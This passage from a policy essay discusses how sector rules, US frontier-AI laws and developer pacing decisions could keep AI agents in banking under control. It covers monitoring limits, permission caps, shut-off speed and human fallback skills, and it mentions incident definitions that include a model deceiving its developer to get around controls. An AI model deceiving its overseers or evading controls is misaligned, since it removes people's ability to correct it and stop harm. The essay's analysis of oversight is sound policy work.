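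Nagaraj and Lee are less hopeful about such controls. They argue that monitoring can't remove the risk of irreversible harm from a shared model, so regulators need to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent takes it. That is realistic for a payment that becomes final immediately, but less so if the payment system can hold large transfers for an hour. Some completed trades can also be reversed, as when exchanges canceled thousands that had been made at absurd prices in the flash crash. The numbers in the paper are illustrative and don't establish how large the risk is.

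Reliability thresholds could make joint failure more likely. If only two models are dependable enough to pass, every bank has to use one of them, and a fault in either affects a large part of the system. A bank has little reason to choose a slightly worse model for variety, because it would bear the extra errors while all the others shared the benefit. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, firms spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

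A shared way of reasoning can also harm customers without any system breaking down. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of lenders that subtract a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's credit score. Suppose two applicants both deserve a score of 70 and the pass mark is 65. The one with a long credit history loses two points and gets the loan, while the one with a short history loses eight and is refused. Each lender passes its own check because it treats equal final scores equally, but the second applicant may be refused everywhere. A single lender using this method would also refuse the second applicant, so the example is better evidence that the check is too narrow than that interaction is dangerous. The proposed remedy, monitoring the combined results of all the agents and comparing them with what the bank expected, is useful for both problems.

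### Rules aimed at developers

Three US states have passed laws that apply to the companies developing the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
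| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws cover some activities that sector rules don't. California's, for example, requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models. But the laws rely mainly on disclosure and don't set a level of reliability or alignment that a model must meet before a developer can use it for research. Illinois's audits come closest to a bank's independent validation, though an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may have little to report if the framework is weak.

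Reporting is also too slow to stop an incident like the one in July. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 and died down on July 12, so even a report filed within 72 hours could have arrived after it was over. Reports can still help regulators and other developers prevent the next one. The definition of an incident in California's law includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test that went wrong fits that exception.

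Under a reliability threshold, a bank gives an AI agent more freedom as the agent improves. Developers' own frameworks often do the opposite, tightening restrictions as a system becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, for example, describes stronger safeguards for Astra because the model might have become too good at hacking. This approach suits the problem of control better, but OpenAI wrote the threshold and can revise it.

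Some developers now want outside limits. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI has also asked governments to require companies that develop or deploy models to secure their systems. Its interest in binding rules fits the earlier argument about competition, because the rules would also apply to its rivals.

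Anthropic has acted without such a rule. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait is the closest thing to a threshold on internal use that any of these companies has announced, but it doesn't require the model to pass any test.

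The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is this small partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a model of future AI progress. Even so, a delay at one developer should postpone dangerous capabilities by less than its own length if researchers can do other work in the meantime and competitors keep going. What Anthropic learns about security from the delay may be worth more than the added days.

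### How sector rules could still help

Sector rules can limit what an AI system is able to do even if nobody knows its aims, which is probably the strongest argument that they reduce the danger of misaligned AI. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. Suppose an agent can take up to $500 from each of 10,000 accounts. If a bank restricts it to ten accounts, the most it can take falls from $5 million to $5,000, whether it does so by mistake or deliberately. Withholding a permission also keeps working as models improve, while a monitor has to improve with them.

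The argument holds only if the limit works technically and the bank keeps it after years of good results. The July incident shows that the first is not guaranteed, and staged release works against the second by encouraging the bank to widen an agent's authority as evidence of reliability builds up. A rule that permanently withheld a few powers from agents, such as granting access to other agents, would protect control better than one that released them after enough successful trials.

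Shut-off procedures help against every route to losing control if people can still use them. OpenAI's 35 seconds would be fast enough to stop most lending mistakes, but in the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, so fast markets need automatic stops. A bank also needs a way to assess loans without its AI agent. If it can turn the agent off within a minute but takes six months to hire people who can do the work, managers will hesitate to turn the agent off. Bank supervisors already ask firms to prepare for the loss of important services, so they could add AI to those preparations without creating a new regime.

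This is also the best reason to preserve human skill. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues include human competence among six capabilities a bank should maintain, alongside controls such as revocable authority. A threshold alone does not maintain human competence, so regulators would have to require practice, such as having staff decide some files without AI.

Finally, regulated banks and hospitals are also customers. If they refuse to buy undependable models, developers have a commercial reason to make models more consistent and easier to monitor, which could also benefit buyers that have no regulator. The evidence for this effect is weak so far. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over two years in which regulated firms were already buying AI. Demand for dependability could also speed up delegation, because it rewards models that institutions will trust with more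 authority. Buyers would do more to keep AI under control if they demanded more than dependability. For example, a group of large banks could refuse to buy from any developer that does not let independent investigators examine a serious incident. The developer would have to take that seriously, even though no bank supervisor can order it to allow the investigation.
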